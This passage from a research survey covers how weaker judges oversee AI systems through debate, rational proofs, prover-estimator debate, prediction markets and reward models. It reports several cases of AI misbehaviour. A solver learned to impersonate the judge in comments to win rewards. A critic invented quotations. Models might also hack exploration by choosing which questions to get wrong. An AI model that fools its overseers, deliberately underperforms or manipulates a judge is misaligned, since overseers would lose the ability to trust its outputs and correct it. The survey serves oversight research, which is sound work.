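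In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judge summarised what the critic said instead of checking it, and seems to have treated the critic as a replacement for its own work. The advocates model leaves out this possibility because its council always reads the evidence. But the critics in these pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain from listening to them. With only five pairings, the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the pattern as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach.

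Rebuttals added almost nothing. On the pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second one-sided advocate also didn't match the critic's effect for the strong Qwen pairing. The benefit came from an independent look at the solution rather than further argument about it.

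People may use debates differently than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading an argument by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the one-sided condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve, and it ended only modestly above chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

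### Training debaters

The debaters in those experiments all followed instructions and were not trained with rewards. The incentive argument is about what debaters learn to do when they are rewarded for winning, so training them tests it more directly. An early attempt, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained models to argue about a text that the judge couldn't see. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters got stronger. However, hidden texts suit debate well because the debaters can quote passages the judge couldn't otherwise see.

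In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both solver and critic. The solver received a reward of r, the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. Correct answers were available, but the reward did not use them.

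Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell even as rewards rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

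The critic was rewarded only for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, and it learned to do this even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The researchers used limits of up to 150 words, but these also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

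Rebuttals did help in one version of this experiment, in which Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. Letting the solver answer the critic kept the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy. With the normal judge, it made no difference. So although rebuttals added little in prompted debates, they may help more in training, especially when the judge can't work out the answer itself.

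It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic was no better than none. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with best-of-N selection, keeping the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. In its tests, by contrast, adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting better critiques added almost nothing. The main tests used just 28 questions, though, and best-of-N may miss tricks that a critic or solver would learn over a long training run.

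Arcadia Alignment also came closest to examining effort. It gave a solver without a critic enough extra thinking tokens to match the length of the longest debate. Debate still produced more accurate solutions on programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on formal proofs. This compares two ways of using a fixed amount of computation, but it doesn't show how much a debater chooses to search when searching reduces its reward.

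None of these experiments measures that choice. A developer could measure it by penalizing each search and counting the searches under different rewards. The advocates model predicts that a single AI system rewarded for any change in the decision will stop once it finds evidence for one side. A debater whose opponent has just produced evidence should keep searching if the reward for a draw is large enough, and give up if only the reward for a win is.

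## Paying for computation that a weaker checker cannot repeat

Some questions can be answered without new evidence, but only with more computation than the person asking can do. For example, everyone already has the facts that determine whether a timetable ever puts two trains on the same track at the same time. In such cases, the research being paid for is the computation itself. The prover, such as an AI system, does the computation. The checker is a person or a weaker model that pays for the answer but cannot repeat the work.

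### Buying an exact count

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) uses a proper scoring rule to pay for a computation of this kind. A logical formula with n yes-or-no inputs has 2^n possible combinations of inputs, and the checker wants to know how many of them make the formula true. The checker can test any one combination quickly, but testing them all is infeasible when n is 100.

The prover reports the fraction r of combinations that make the formula true. The checker picks one combination at random, evaluates the formula on it, and pays the Brier score for r as a forecast of the result. If the true fraction is p, the result is "true" with probability p, so a prover that knows the exact count will report it, and an inexact report loses (r − p)² on average. (Azar and Micali scale the payments so that the loss is twice this.)

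The checker could estimate the fraction by drawing its own sample, but no small sample can distinguish exactly half the combinations from one more than half. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a classical proof, which must be reliable even if the prover is malicious, can't settle every question of this kind with one message. Azar and Micali need only one message because they assume the prover will maximise its payment.

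They also assume that the prover has unlimited computing power. Miscounting a single combination shifts the report by 2^(−n) and costs only 2^(−2n). With 20 inputs there are about a million combinations, and one mistake costs less than a trillionth of the payment range. Suppose each evaluation costs the prover a millionth of that range. Counting everything would cost 1.05, more than the largest possible payment. If about half the combinations make the formula true, the prover should test 500 random combinations, based on the sample-size calculation for coin flips, and report the share that make it true. That report is typically off by 2.2 percentage points, and error and effort together cost the prover only 0.001.

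The designer gets a decent estimate, but it doesn't help decide whether the formula is true for more than half of the input combinations. To make the last combination worth testing, the designer would have to multiply every payment by about two million. Each additional input cuts the incentive to test that last combination by a factor of four.

### The reward gap

Guo, Hubacek, Rosen and Vald defined the reward gap to measure this problem. It is the least a prover can lose, across all inputs, by always giving a wrong answer, divided by the largest possible payment. For the formula, the gap is 2^(−2n).

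The gap is larger when there are fewer items to count. *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, 2024) describes one of Azar and Micali's later protocols, in which the prover reports how many of n stored bits are 1 and the checker looks at one bit. A wrong count loses at least 1/n², or a millionth when n is 1,000. A prover that has read 999 bits and guesses the last one loses half a millionth on average, so it will read that bit only if reading it costs less than that. This is still a weak incentive, but a designer can afford to raise payments in proportion to n², though not in proportion to 2^(2n).

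Asking about intermediate steps widens the gap further. Suppose a computation is a tree of simple two-input operations with d levels. In a protocol by Campanelli and Gennaro, the prover announces the final result and the two values that went into the last operation. The checker redoes that operation, picks one of the two values at random, and asks for the inputs that produced it, repeating this down to the original data. If a result is wrong but the operation checks out, at least one of its two inputs is wrong too, so the checker picks a wrong one at least half the time at each level. It therefore catches a false result with probability at least 2^(−d). For a tree that combines 1,024 numbers, d is 10 and this probability is about one in a thousand.

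Guo and colleagues also limited the prover to realistic computing power, which lets the designer use cryptography. They call the result a rational argument. In a rational argument, a prover that is wrong noticeably often must lose a noticeable amount, where "noticeable" means at least one over some fixed power of the problem's size. An early version for general computations relied on encryption too slow for practical use. Campanelli and colleagues built a faster one, in which the prover takes on the order of T log T steps for a computation of T steps, and the checker reads only a few positions of the input.

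Their method also covers puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. For these, they prove that short rational proofs without cryptography can't have a noticeable gap. Their alternative pays a prover most when it has a solution, so a prover without one has a reason to look for one first, provided the reward covers the search.

### Debate over a written computation

Rational proofs suit problems with exact definitions, but drafting a contract involves human judgement at many steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the main theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. They use two competing provers instead. The debate is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

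In the simplest version, a task takes T steps, some of which depend on what a person would say. Debater A writes out every step. Debater B names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person if necessary. The debaters predict human judgements from what they have learned about people, so a person is needed only for the judge's check. The number of these checks does not grow with T.

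An honest A only has to carry out the task. An honest B also carries it out and looks for the first place where A's record differs from its own. Each needs on the order of T log T steps, even if the opponent uses unlimited computing power to produce a misleading record. In the original debate proposal, an honest debater might have needed exponentially many steps.

When people disagree, A has to state at each step how likely a person is to say yes. For example, in a review of research on caffeine and learning, A might say that three quarters of raters would find a certain study flawed. If B objects, the judge asks raters, and A wins if the share who find the study flawed is close enough to three quarters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time.

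The number of raters depends on how sensitive the task is. If errors of up to δ in the individual probabilities can shift the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of raters grows with K². It doesn't grow with T, but it can still be enormous. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements on one disputed step. (A version that the researchers checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.)

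In the version without disagreement, a false record loses the whole prize to an opponent that checks it, which gives the strongest possible incentive to be right. But suppose a win is worth 1 and doing the computation costs either debater 0.1. If A always did the work, B would have no reason to check it, but if B never checked, A could write down anything. In equilibrium, A invents its record 10% of the time and B checks 10% of the time, so 9% of all records are false and go unchallenged. Doubling the prize halves how often A invents its record and how often B checks. A developer who charges for computation can therefore make false records rare by raising the prize, but can't eliminate them this way.

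### Flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, this could mean explaining why every line works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

Recursive debate examines only part of the argument. A breaks its claim into a few subclaims, B picks one that it says is false, and A breaks that one down in turn, until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious weakness of this method, the obfuscated arguments problem.

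Suppose a number x is the product of two large, secret primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Debater A claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these subclaims is false, but neither knows which. If A splits each challenged claim into q subclaims, for d levels, and debater B picks which to challenge at random, B reaches the flaw with probability 1/q^d, or one in 100,000 for ten subclaims and five levels. The judge can't accept B's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because B could say that about a sound argument too.

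### Betting on the subclaims

B does know something useful, namely that about one subclaim in ten is false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let B state this knowledge as probabilities. A becomes the prover and B the estimator, and the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
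2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from those probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this number minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the reverse, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing. The estimator's payment is the prover's with the sign changed.
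5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with the probability that the estimator gave to that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the estimator gives a 0.6 chance that a program works. The prover challenges this estimate as too low and splits the program into two halves. If the estimator then gives a 0.9 chance that both halves work, it has contradicted itself, and the prover earns 0.3 on average. If the estimator gives 0.6 again, neither side gains, and the dispute moves to one of the halves.

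In effect, the estimator quotes a price for a share that pays 1 if the claim is true, and the prover can buy or sell one share at that price. If the price equals the correct probability, the estimator loses nothing on average, whichever way the prover bets. If the price is off by e, the estimator loses e on average, but only if the prover can tell whether the price is too high or too low. The Brier penalty for the same error would be only e².

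In the example of the secret primes, the estimator predicts that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and gives each a 0.9 chance of being true. This is consistent with its prediction that x isn't prime. The prover can bet that 0.9 is too low for some subclaim, but whichever it picks is false one time in ten, so the bet earns nothing on average and the estimator defeats the false argument without finding a factor.

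### When small doubts add up

A dishonest estimator can use the same method against a true argument. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false, so the conclusion is certainly false, and give each subclaim a 0.9 chance of being true. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 0.1 off on any subclaim the prover picks.

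Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. For the ten-part argument, ρ is 10. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4, whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

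The stakes in each round are ρ times those in the round before. In the ten-part argument, the estimator's error shrinks to a tenth but the stakes grow tenfold, so an honest prover can still win back what it lost earlier. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even if it is true. The developer loses some correct answers this way, but the protocol doesn't reward false ones. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one bad step can ruin them, so the paper suggests checking those by machine and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

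The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined as authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected version, from July 2026, instead uses the separate probability of an error in each subclaim.

### Debaters that cut corners

If the last round has a stake of 1 and the argument has d levels, an honest prover with a stable argument expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A prover that is right about a fraction x of questions earns at most about x times that amount against a suitable estimator. With five levels and ρ = 4, a developer needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal. Recursive debate with ten subclaims per level would need on the order of 100,000.

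The guarantee allows for imperfect players. If the estimator gets within ε/ρ^(d+1) of its best response and the prover gets equally close to its own best result, the prover is right about more than 1 − 5ε of questions, provided that it can answer the subclaims and its arguments are almost always stable. For an argument with five levels, the amounts are these:

| Stability ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed reward | Shortfall allowed for 95% accuracy |
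|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.00016 |
| 4 | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 |
| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |

Real training is unlikely to get this close to an optimum. A penalty for computation also reduces the same small margin. When ρ is 4, being right always instead of half the time raises the prover's guaranteed reward by about 0.00012. If the penalty for the extra work is larger than that, the theorem no longer guarantees that the prover gains by doing it. A developer can remove the penalty or multiply the rewards, but multiplying the rewards also multiplies their random variation, so the difference is no easier to learn from.

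The theorem bounds the estimator's work only loosely, by a multiple of the prover's work that includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof also shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it constructs one using the correct answers, which a developer doesn't have. The developer has to hope that training finds something similar.

UK AISI's alignment agenda of May 2025 adds that a model might prevent training from reaching an equilibrium by deliberately not trying certain strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. A capable model with 95% accuracy might still choose which 5% of questions to get wrong. The agenda also predicts that most real arguments will have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may first have to interpret the question, and a wrong interpretation undermines everything that follows.

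### Work from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* aims for a stronger guarantee, that honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator that responds well to the prover, so this stronger guarantee would depend less on training both sides close to an optimum. Charging for computation could still make honest play a losing strategy.

Other work tries to do without the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that consult human judgement. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports a small single-prover implementation on 50 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The computation took a majority vote over random partial views of each image. The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but not that it saves the checker work, because the checker could have estimated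 the vote without the prover by looking at about as many views as it examined in the protocol. A prover becomes useful when later steps depend on earlier answers, and these computations had no such steps.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that debate theory should centre on learning instead of hard computation. Most of the theory gives the AI an advantage in solving problems that are hard in the worst case, but even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases. If an AI knows more than its judge mainly because it has learned from more data, limiting the steps in a debate does not account for much of what the judge would need to repeat.

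## Markets that pay each forecaster for improving the estimate

In prover-estimator debate, one AI system states a probability and another bets that the probability is wrong. A prediction market lets any number of participants make such bets, all trading on a single public probability. The designer doesn't have to decide whom to ask, because anyone who can improve the estimate has a reason to trade.

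An ordinary betting market needs someone to take the other side of each bet, and few people will do that on an obscure question. A designer who pays several forecasters separately avoids this problem, but pays repeatedly for the same knowledge and still has to combine the answers. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed market scoring rules to solve the problems with both approaches.

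### Paying for the change

The designer posts a starting probability, which any participant can change. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the log score of the new probability minus the log score of the old one, times a stake b. If a participant moved the probability of what actually happened from q to r, the payment is

b ln(r/q).

The previous report's score doesn't depend on the new report, so subtracting it leaves the rule proper. But the designer now pays for improvement over the previous report. A forecaster who does no research and reports 0.5 earns 0.75 under the Brier score, but nothing in a market that already stands at 0.5.

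When the designer adds up the payments, each participant's new score cancels the next participant's old score, so the total depends only on the first and last probabilities, as Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. The last probability can't exceed 1, so a market that starts at 0.5 never costs the designer more than 0.69b, however many people trade. A market that starts at 0.01 could cost 4.6b if the unlikely outcome happens, but its average cost is at most 0.056b if 0.01 is the right starting belief.

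In the patch example, let b be 1 and suppose several reviewers each have a different check, right four times out of five, with independent errors. The first reviewer's result moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. The second reviewer sees this before trading. If the second result agrees with the first, the probability moves to 0.94 (or 0.06), and otherwise it returns to 0.5. The average gains are these:

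| Reviewer | Average gain from the check | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Second | 0.126 | 0.319 |
| Third | 0.092 | 0.412 |
| Fourth | 0.067 | 0.479 |

If each check costs 0.10, the first two reviewers will run theirs, but the third will do so only if the first two disagreed. Disagreement returns the probability to 0.5, which makes the third check worth 0.193 again. After two matching results, it is worth only 0.045. The market therefore directs work towards questions that are still open.

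However, participants can lose money. A reviewer who moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.47 if the patch works and loses 0.92 if it fails. The risk of loss protects the designer from bluffers, since a reviewer who moves to 0.8 without checking the patch loses 0.22 on average. It also excludes people who can't afford to lose the money.

For a model in training, subtracting the old score makes no difference. Under GRPO, every response in a group has the same old score, so it cancels out. But the model may behave differently if it sees the current probability before deciding how much to research.

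### No reward for repeating a check

A reviewer who reruns the first reviewer's check and gets the same result has no reason to move the probability, so they earn nothing. Paying nothing for reruns saves work if the check is a program that gives the same result every time. It also stops copies of one model from earning a reward for agreeing with each other. If a copy repeats the first reviewer's errors but treats its result as new evidence, it moves the probability from 0.8 to 0.94 and loses 0.11 on average.

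Paying for reports regardless of what they add has the opposite effect. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, simulated markets in which a sponsor funds a monitor to gather evidence. When the sponsor paid for each report instead of for new evidence, the monitor filled the record with repeats. The average number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world, each of which had up to 60 contracts.

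An overseer may want a check repeated in case the first reviewer made a mistake. Suppose one first report in forty records the wrong result. Someone who reruns the check will usually confirm the report and earn nothing, since the market pays only for overturning a result. One time in forty, the rerun will move the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, for an expected gain of 0.83. A rerun therefore earns 0.021 on average, about a fifth of what the check costs. An overseer may need a confirmation before relying on the result, but one who wants routine replication has to pay for it separately.

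### Waiting and bluffing

In the patch example, a reviewer who has a result should report it at once, because reporting second cuts the expected gain from 0.193 to 0.126. This changes when two findings are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

Suppose a patch works only if both of its parts are sound, and each part independently has a probability of one half of being sound. The market's estimate that the patch works starts at 0.25. Alice has examined one part and Bob the other, and Alice can trade both before and after Bob. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) studies this arrangement as the Alice-Bob-Alice market. If Alice reports honestly at the start, she expects to earn 0.216 and Bob 0.347. If she waits until Bob has traded, the amounts are reversed.

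Alice might do better still by bluffing. If her part is broken, she can raise the probability to 0.5, as she would if it were sound, and lose 0.41. If Bob believes her and finds his own part sound, he might raise it to 0.99, and Alice then earns 4.6 by lowering it to zero. If Bob expects this, he will trust her first report less, so the market will take longer to reach an accurate estimate.

*The Structure of Signals* (2012) describes the general result, which Chen and others established in a 2010 paper. Honest reporting is an equilibrium when the signals are independent of each other given the outcome, as with the separate checks. When the signals are independent before anyone knows the outcome, as with the two parts, bluffing can be profitable. One solution is to let each participant trade only once, which makes honesty optimal, as *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) notes.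 In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) instead change the payments so that participants are truthful without such conditions. Their markets have a larger worst-case loss, but they prove that no smaller loss would suffice.

Limiting everyone to one trade doesn't solve the problem of who does the research. If examining each part costs 0.25, examining both costs 0.50 and earns 0.56. But whoever goes first expects to earn only 0.216, less than the 0.25 they would spend, so nobody starts.

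### When prices reveal everything

In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz described a deeper problem with paying for research through a market, which is that prices can't be fully informative when research is costly. If the price reflects everything that informed traders know, anyone can learn it for free by reading the price, so nobody will pay for research. But if nobody does research, the price contains no information and research becomes profitable again.

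The usual answer is to assume noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information. Their trades make the price a less accurate guide to what informed traders know, and their losses pay for other people's research. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) offers an alternative that depends on how traders' dislike of risk varies with their wealth. Research needs noise traders to pay for it under one common assumption about this relationship, but under another, the price combines traders' information imperfectly even without noise, so research keeps some value.

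In Hanson's market, the designer's subsidy funds informed traders' profits in place of noise traders' losses, and a researcher locks in a bet before anyone else can see the new price. The forum post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests setting the subsidy parameter, b, according to how important the question is. It adds that the designer pays for information that everyone else gets free, so a designer who counts only its own benefit will buy too little of it.

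The subsidy for further research also shrinks as the estimate improves. With b equal to 1 and a check that costs 0.10, research stops once the probability passes about 0.98, because even a perfect check would then earn less than it costs. The reviewer who looks for rare failures faces the same problem. The designer can raise b to fund more research, but each further reduction in doubt costs more.

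Some evidence of this effect comes from the stock market. Lopez-Lira and Tang, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that GPT-4 could predict returns from company news, but that returns became less predictable as more people adopted such models.

### A market in what a judge will think

Hanson's market needs an outcome, so for questions that nobody can check directly, Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes using a human judge's final opinion. One model, the predictor, states the probability that the judge will eventually say yes. A second model, the adversary, then presents an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing, and the judge gives a final opinion. Training rewards the predictor for matching that opinion at each step, and the adversary for how far each argument moves the prediction. After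 training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor.

Suppose the predictor initially assigns a 0.5 probability that a patch works. The adversary produces a failing test, the prediction falls to 0.1, and the adversary earns 0.4. After enough training, the predictor should assign 0.1 from the start, because it has learned which arguments the adversary would find.

The adversary then has nothing to earn, which is the Grossman-Stiglitz problem again. If searching takes any resources, the adversary will stop, and the predictor may become less accurate on new questions. The adversary could also earn rewards by moving the prediction back and forth. It could present the favourable evidence first, moving the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, and then the unfavourable evidence, moving it back. That earns 0.6 for no overall change, whereas in Hanson's market a round trip earns nothing.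 Hubinger therefore requires both models to be myopic, meaning that each optimises only its reward for the current step.

A comment on the post raises a different limitation. With this method, the judge has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments presented, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better. If each argument can add only two numbers, debate can settle the sum of N numbers in about log N steps, while this method needs about N.

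In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a version in which two copies of the same model played the predictor and the adversary for up to ten rounds. They compared the predictor's final answers with its first ones on five sets of questions. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on average for the Qwen models. For the GPT and Llama families, the average changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5. Both copies started with the same knowledge and neither could look anything up, so any gain came from using that knowledge better. Some of the gain may have come from thinking for longer, since the comparison was with a single first answer. The models followed instructions and received no training reward, so the experiment didn't test the incentives.

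*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends Hubinger's scheme beyond yes-or-no questions. Its version pays for each message according to how much it improved the judge's decision, minus the cost of producing it. The improvement is calculated only after all the messages are in, so a misleading message earns nothing or makes a loss if a later one exposes it.

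They also show how research costs can make this scheme fail. Suppose a true claim would improve the decision by 1. A cheap rebuttal makes the claim look false, and the evidence that answers the rebuttal costs 100 to produce. Nobody will pay 100 to gain 1, so the true claim would lose, and a model that predicts this won't make the claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm from withholding such claims can't exceed the cost of defending them.

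### Settling on a later report

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the last participant's forecast in place of the outcome. Participants report one at a time, and after each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the last forecast is 0.94, the designer pays the others 94% of what they would have earned if the patch had worked, plus 6% of what they would have earned if it had failed.

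The last participant has seen every earlier forecast, so it knows more than anyone before it. If all the later reports are honest, the first reviewer in the patch example expects the final forecast to equal its own belief on average, so its check is worth 0.193, the same as if the truth would be revealed. But if everyone repeats the starting probability, everyone earns zero.

A participant could still gain by misleading later participants. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay the last k participants a flat fee, so that at least k others with independent information come between any scored report and the forecast used to score it. For checks that are right 80% of the time, their bound requires 21 later checks to keep a false report from shifting the expected final forecast by more than 0.01. If the designer wants 20 scored participants on average, each participant has only a 60% chance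 of being scored. The first check is then worth 0.115 and the second 0.075.

The proof assumes that participants already have their information, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly effort to future work. This is a serious gap, because later participants won't do the research that is supposed to keep earlier ones honest unless the stakes are large enough to cover its cost. By the twenty-first check in a row, the average gain has fallen to about 0.0008, so the stake would have to be about 120 times as large to cover a cost of 0.10. The designer might then pay up to 83 for checks that cost about 2 in total.

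*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the scheme sequential peer prediction rather than really a market. It is more critical of ordinary markets that settle on their own final price, which it describes as bubbles without a fundamental value. Researchers once ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and settled it on the final prices because the replications took too long. The market had predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets, so its accuracy is little evidence of how they would have traded if they had expected to be paid on the final prices. In *Better scoring rules*, Sempere similarly objects that scoring forecasters against one another rewards them for predicting which opinion will become mainstream.

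Another approach is to settle the market using evidence, which participants can submit as well as forecasts (*Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026). For the question of which of two language models is better at some task, the evidence consists of test questions with answers. The market closes after a set number of pieces are submitted and picks the winner at random, with better odds for the model that more of the evidence supports. Hossain and colleagues prove that a participant can gain at most a small amount by holding back evidence. They too assume that participants already have the evidence, and leave out the cost of finding it.

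Some questions have no set date when anyone can settle them. For example, no number of successful runs can prove that a program never crashes, though a single crash would disprove it. In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) propose betting on such claims through options, or equivalently on a game between a verifier and a falsifier. Suppose the claim is that for every input, some setting makes a program finish within a second. The falsifier names an input, the verifier names a setting, and a single run decides the game. This rewards the falsifier for finding a difficult input. When the players have limited ability, however, the price also reflects how well they search, because a false claim can go unrefuted if nobody finds the input that disproves it.

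### Markets with AI participants

Most experiments with AI traders give them their information for free. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports on 1,772 markets run under a market scoring rule. Each had three language models as traders, whose private signals together revealed the answer. In the two easiest of the four kinds of puzzle, the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. This fell to 0.73 in the third kind and to 0.5, no better than a guess, in the hardest, where traders had to reason about what others knew about others' knowledge. Newer models did better on the three easier kinds. They failed about as often on the hardest, but their markets ended near 0.5, while those of earlier models had been confidently wrong. Letting the traders post messages didn't help, and they mostly kept their information to themselves. So a market may fail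 to combine research findings even after someone has paid for them.

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) tested whether forecasters with better information earn more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 reported beliefs based on different signals, and Qian calculated their returns in a betting pool that the winners share. The differences in their returns matched the differences in their information to within 0.05 on the log scale used in the patch example. A copy with the same signal as another added nothing. Two signals that were useless separately but settled a question together had a combined value of 0.62, close to the theoretical 0.69.

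Qian also ran a live pool over 40 rounds, in which three agents saw the same fact through sensors with error rates of 0%, 10% and 25%. In at least four of the five runs, the agent with the perfect sensor ended up with nearly all the money. If the agents had been paying for their sensors, the other two would have had little reason to buy theirs. Hanson's rule gives agents more reason to do second-best research, since it rewards any improvement on the current estimate.

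Chen and colleagues also put Claude agents into six of their simulated worlds, trading on behalf of clients. When the monitor was paid for new evidence, clients of the stronger model earned 12.5 more per episode than clients of the weaker one. When the monitor was paid per report, the difference was 2.9, too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the market with averaging the models' forecasts, which they regard as the better choice when contributors are cooperative and their judgements are easy to collect. A developer's own models may often meet both conditions.

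Most tests of whether research improves forecasts have been done outside markets. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays the history of resolved market questions. Access to research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested, and the improvement was larger when more new evidence had appeared. Every model was still less accurate than the market prices at the time.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that did its own searching, with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40% while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt, so it learned to search better. On 265 questions, it did very slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost. Its lead was widest on questions where the crowd was undecided, and a market scoring rule would also pay most for research on those questions.

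## Paying annotators, reward models and auditors to check

In much of the oversight of AI, a person or a model judges an output without a market or an opponent, and the developer trains or deploys the AI system based on that verdict. Whether these overseers check carefully depends on what their own scores reward, which is often something other than a true verdict.

### Reward models forecast annotators

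Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The reward model gives the answers two numbers, r₁ and r₂, which imply a probability that the annotator picked the first:

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Training a reward model maximises the log score of the probability it assigns to the annotator's choice. The model is therefore a forecaster under a proper scoring rule, but it forecasts which response the annotator will choose.

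Suppose exactly one of two patches works, and a reward model could find out which by running the tests. How much the tests raise its score depends on the annotators. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe an annotator who judges each item carefully with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. If careful judgement always finds the working patch, the tests are worth this much to the reward model:

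| Items the annotator judges carefully | Annotator picks the working patch | Gain in log score from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.193 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.020 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 |

The gain from checking is roughly proportional to the square of the annotator's care, so careless annotators also leave the reward model with almost no incentive to check.

The tests would be just as valuable if annotators usually picked the wrong patch. If 80% of them chose the broken one, perhaps because its explanation was more confident, the gain would again be 0.193, and the reward model would get it by giving the broken patch the higher number.

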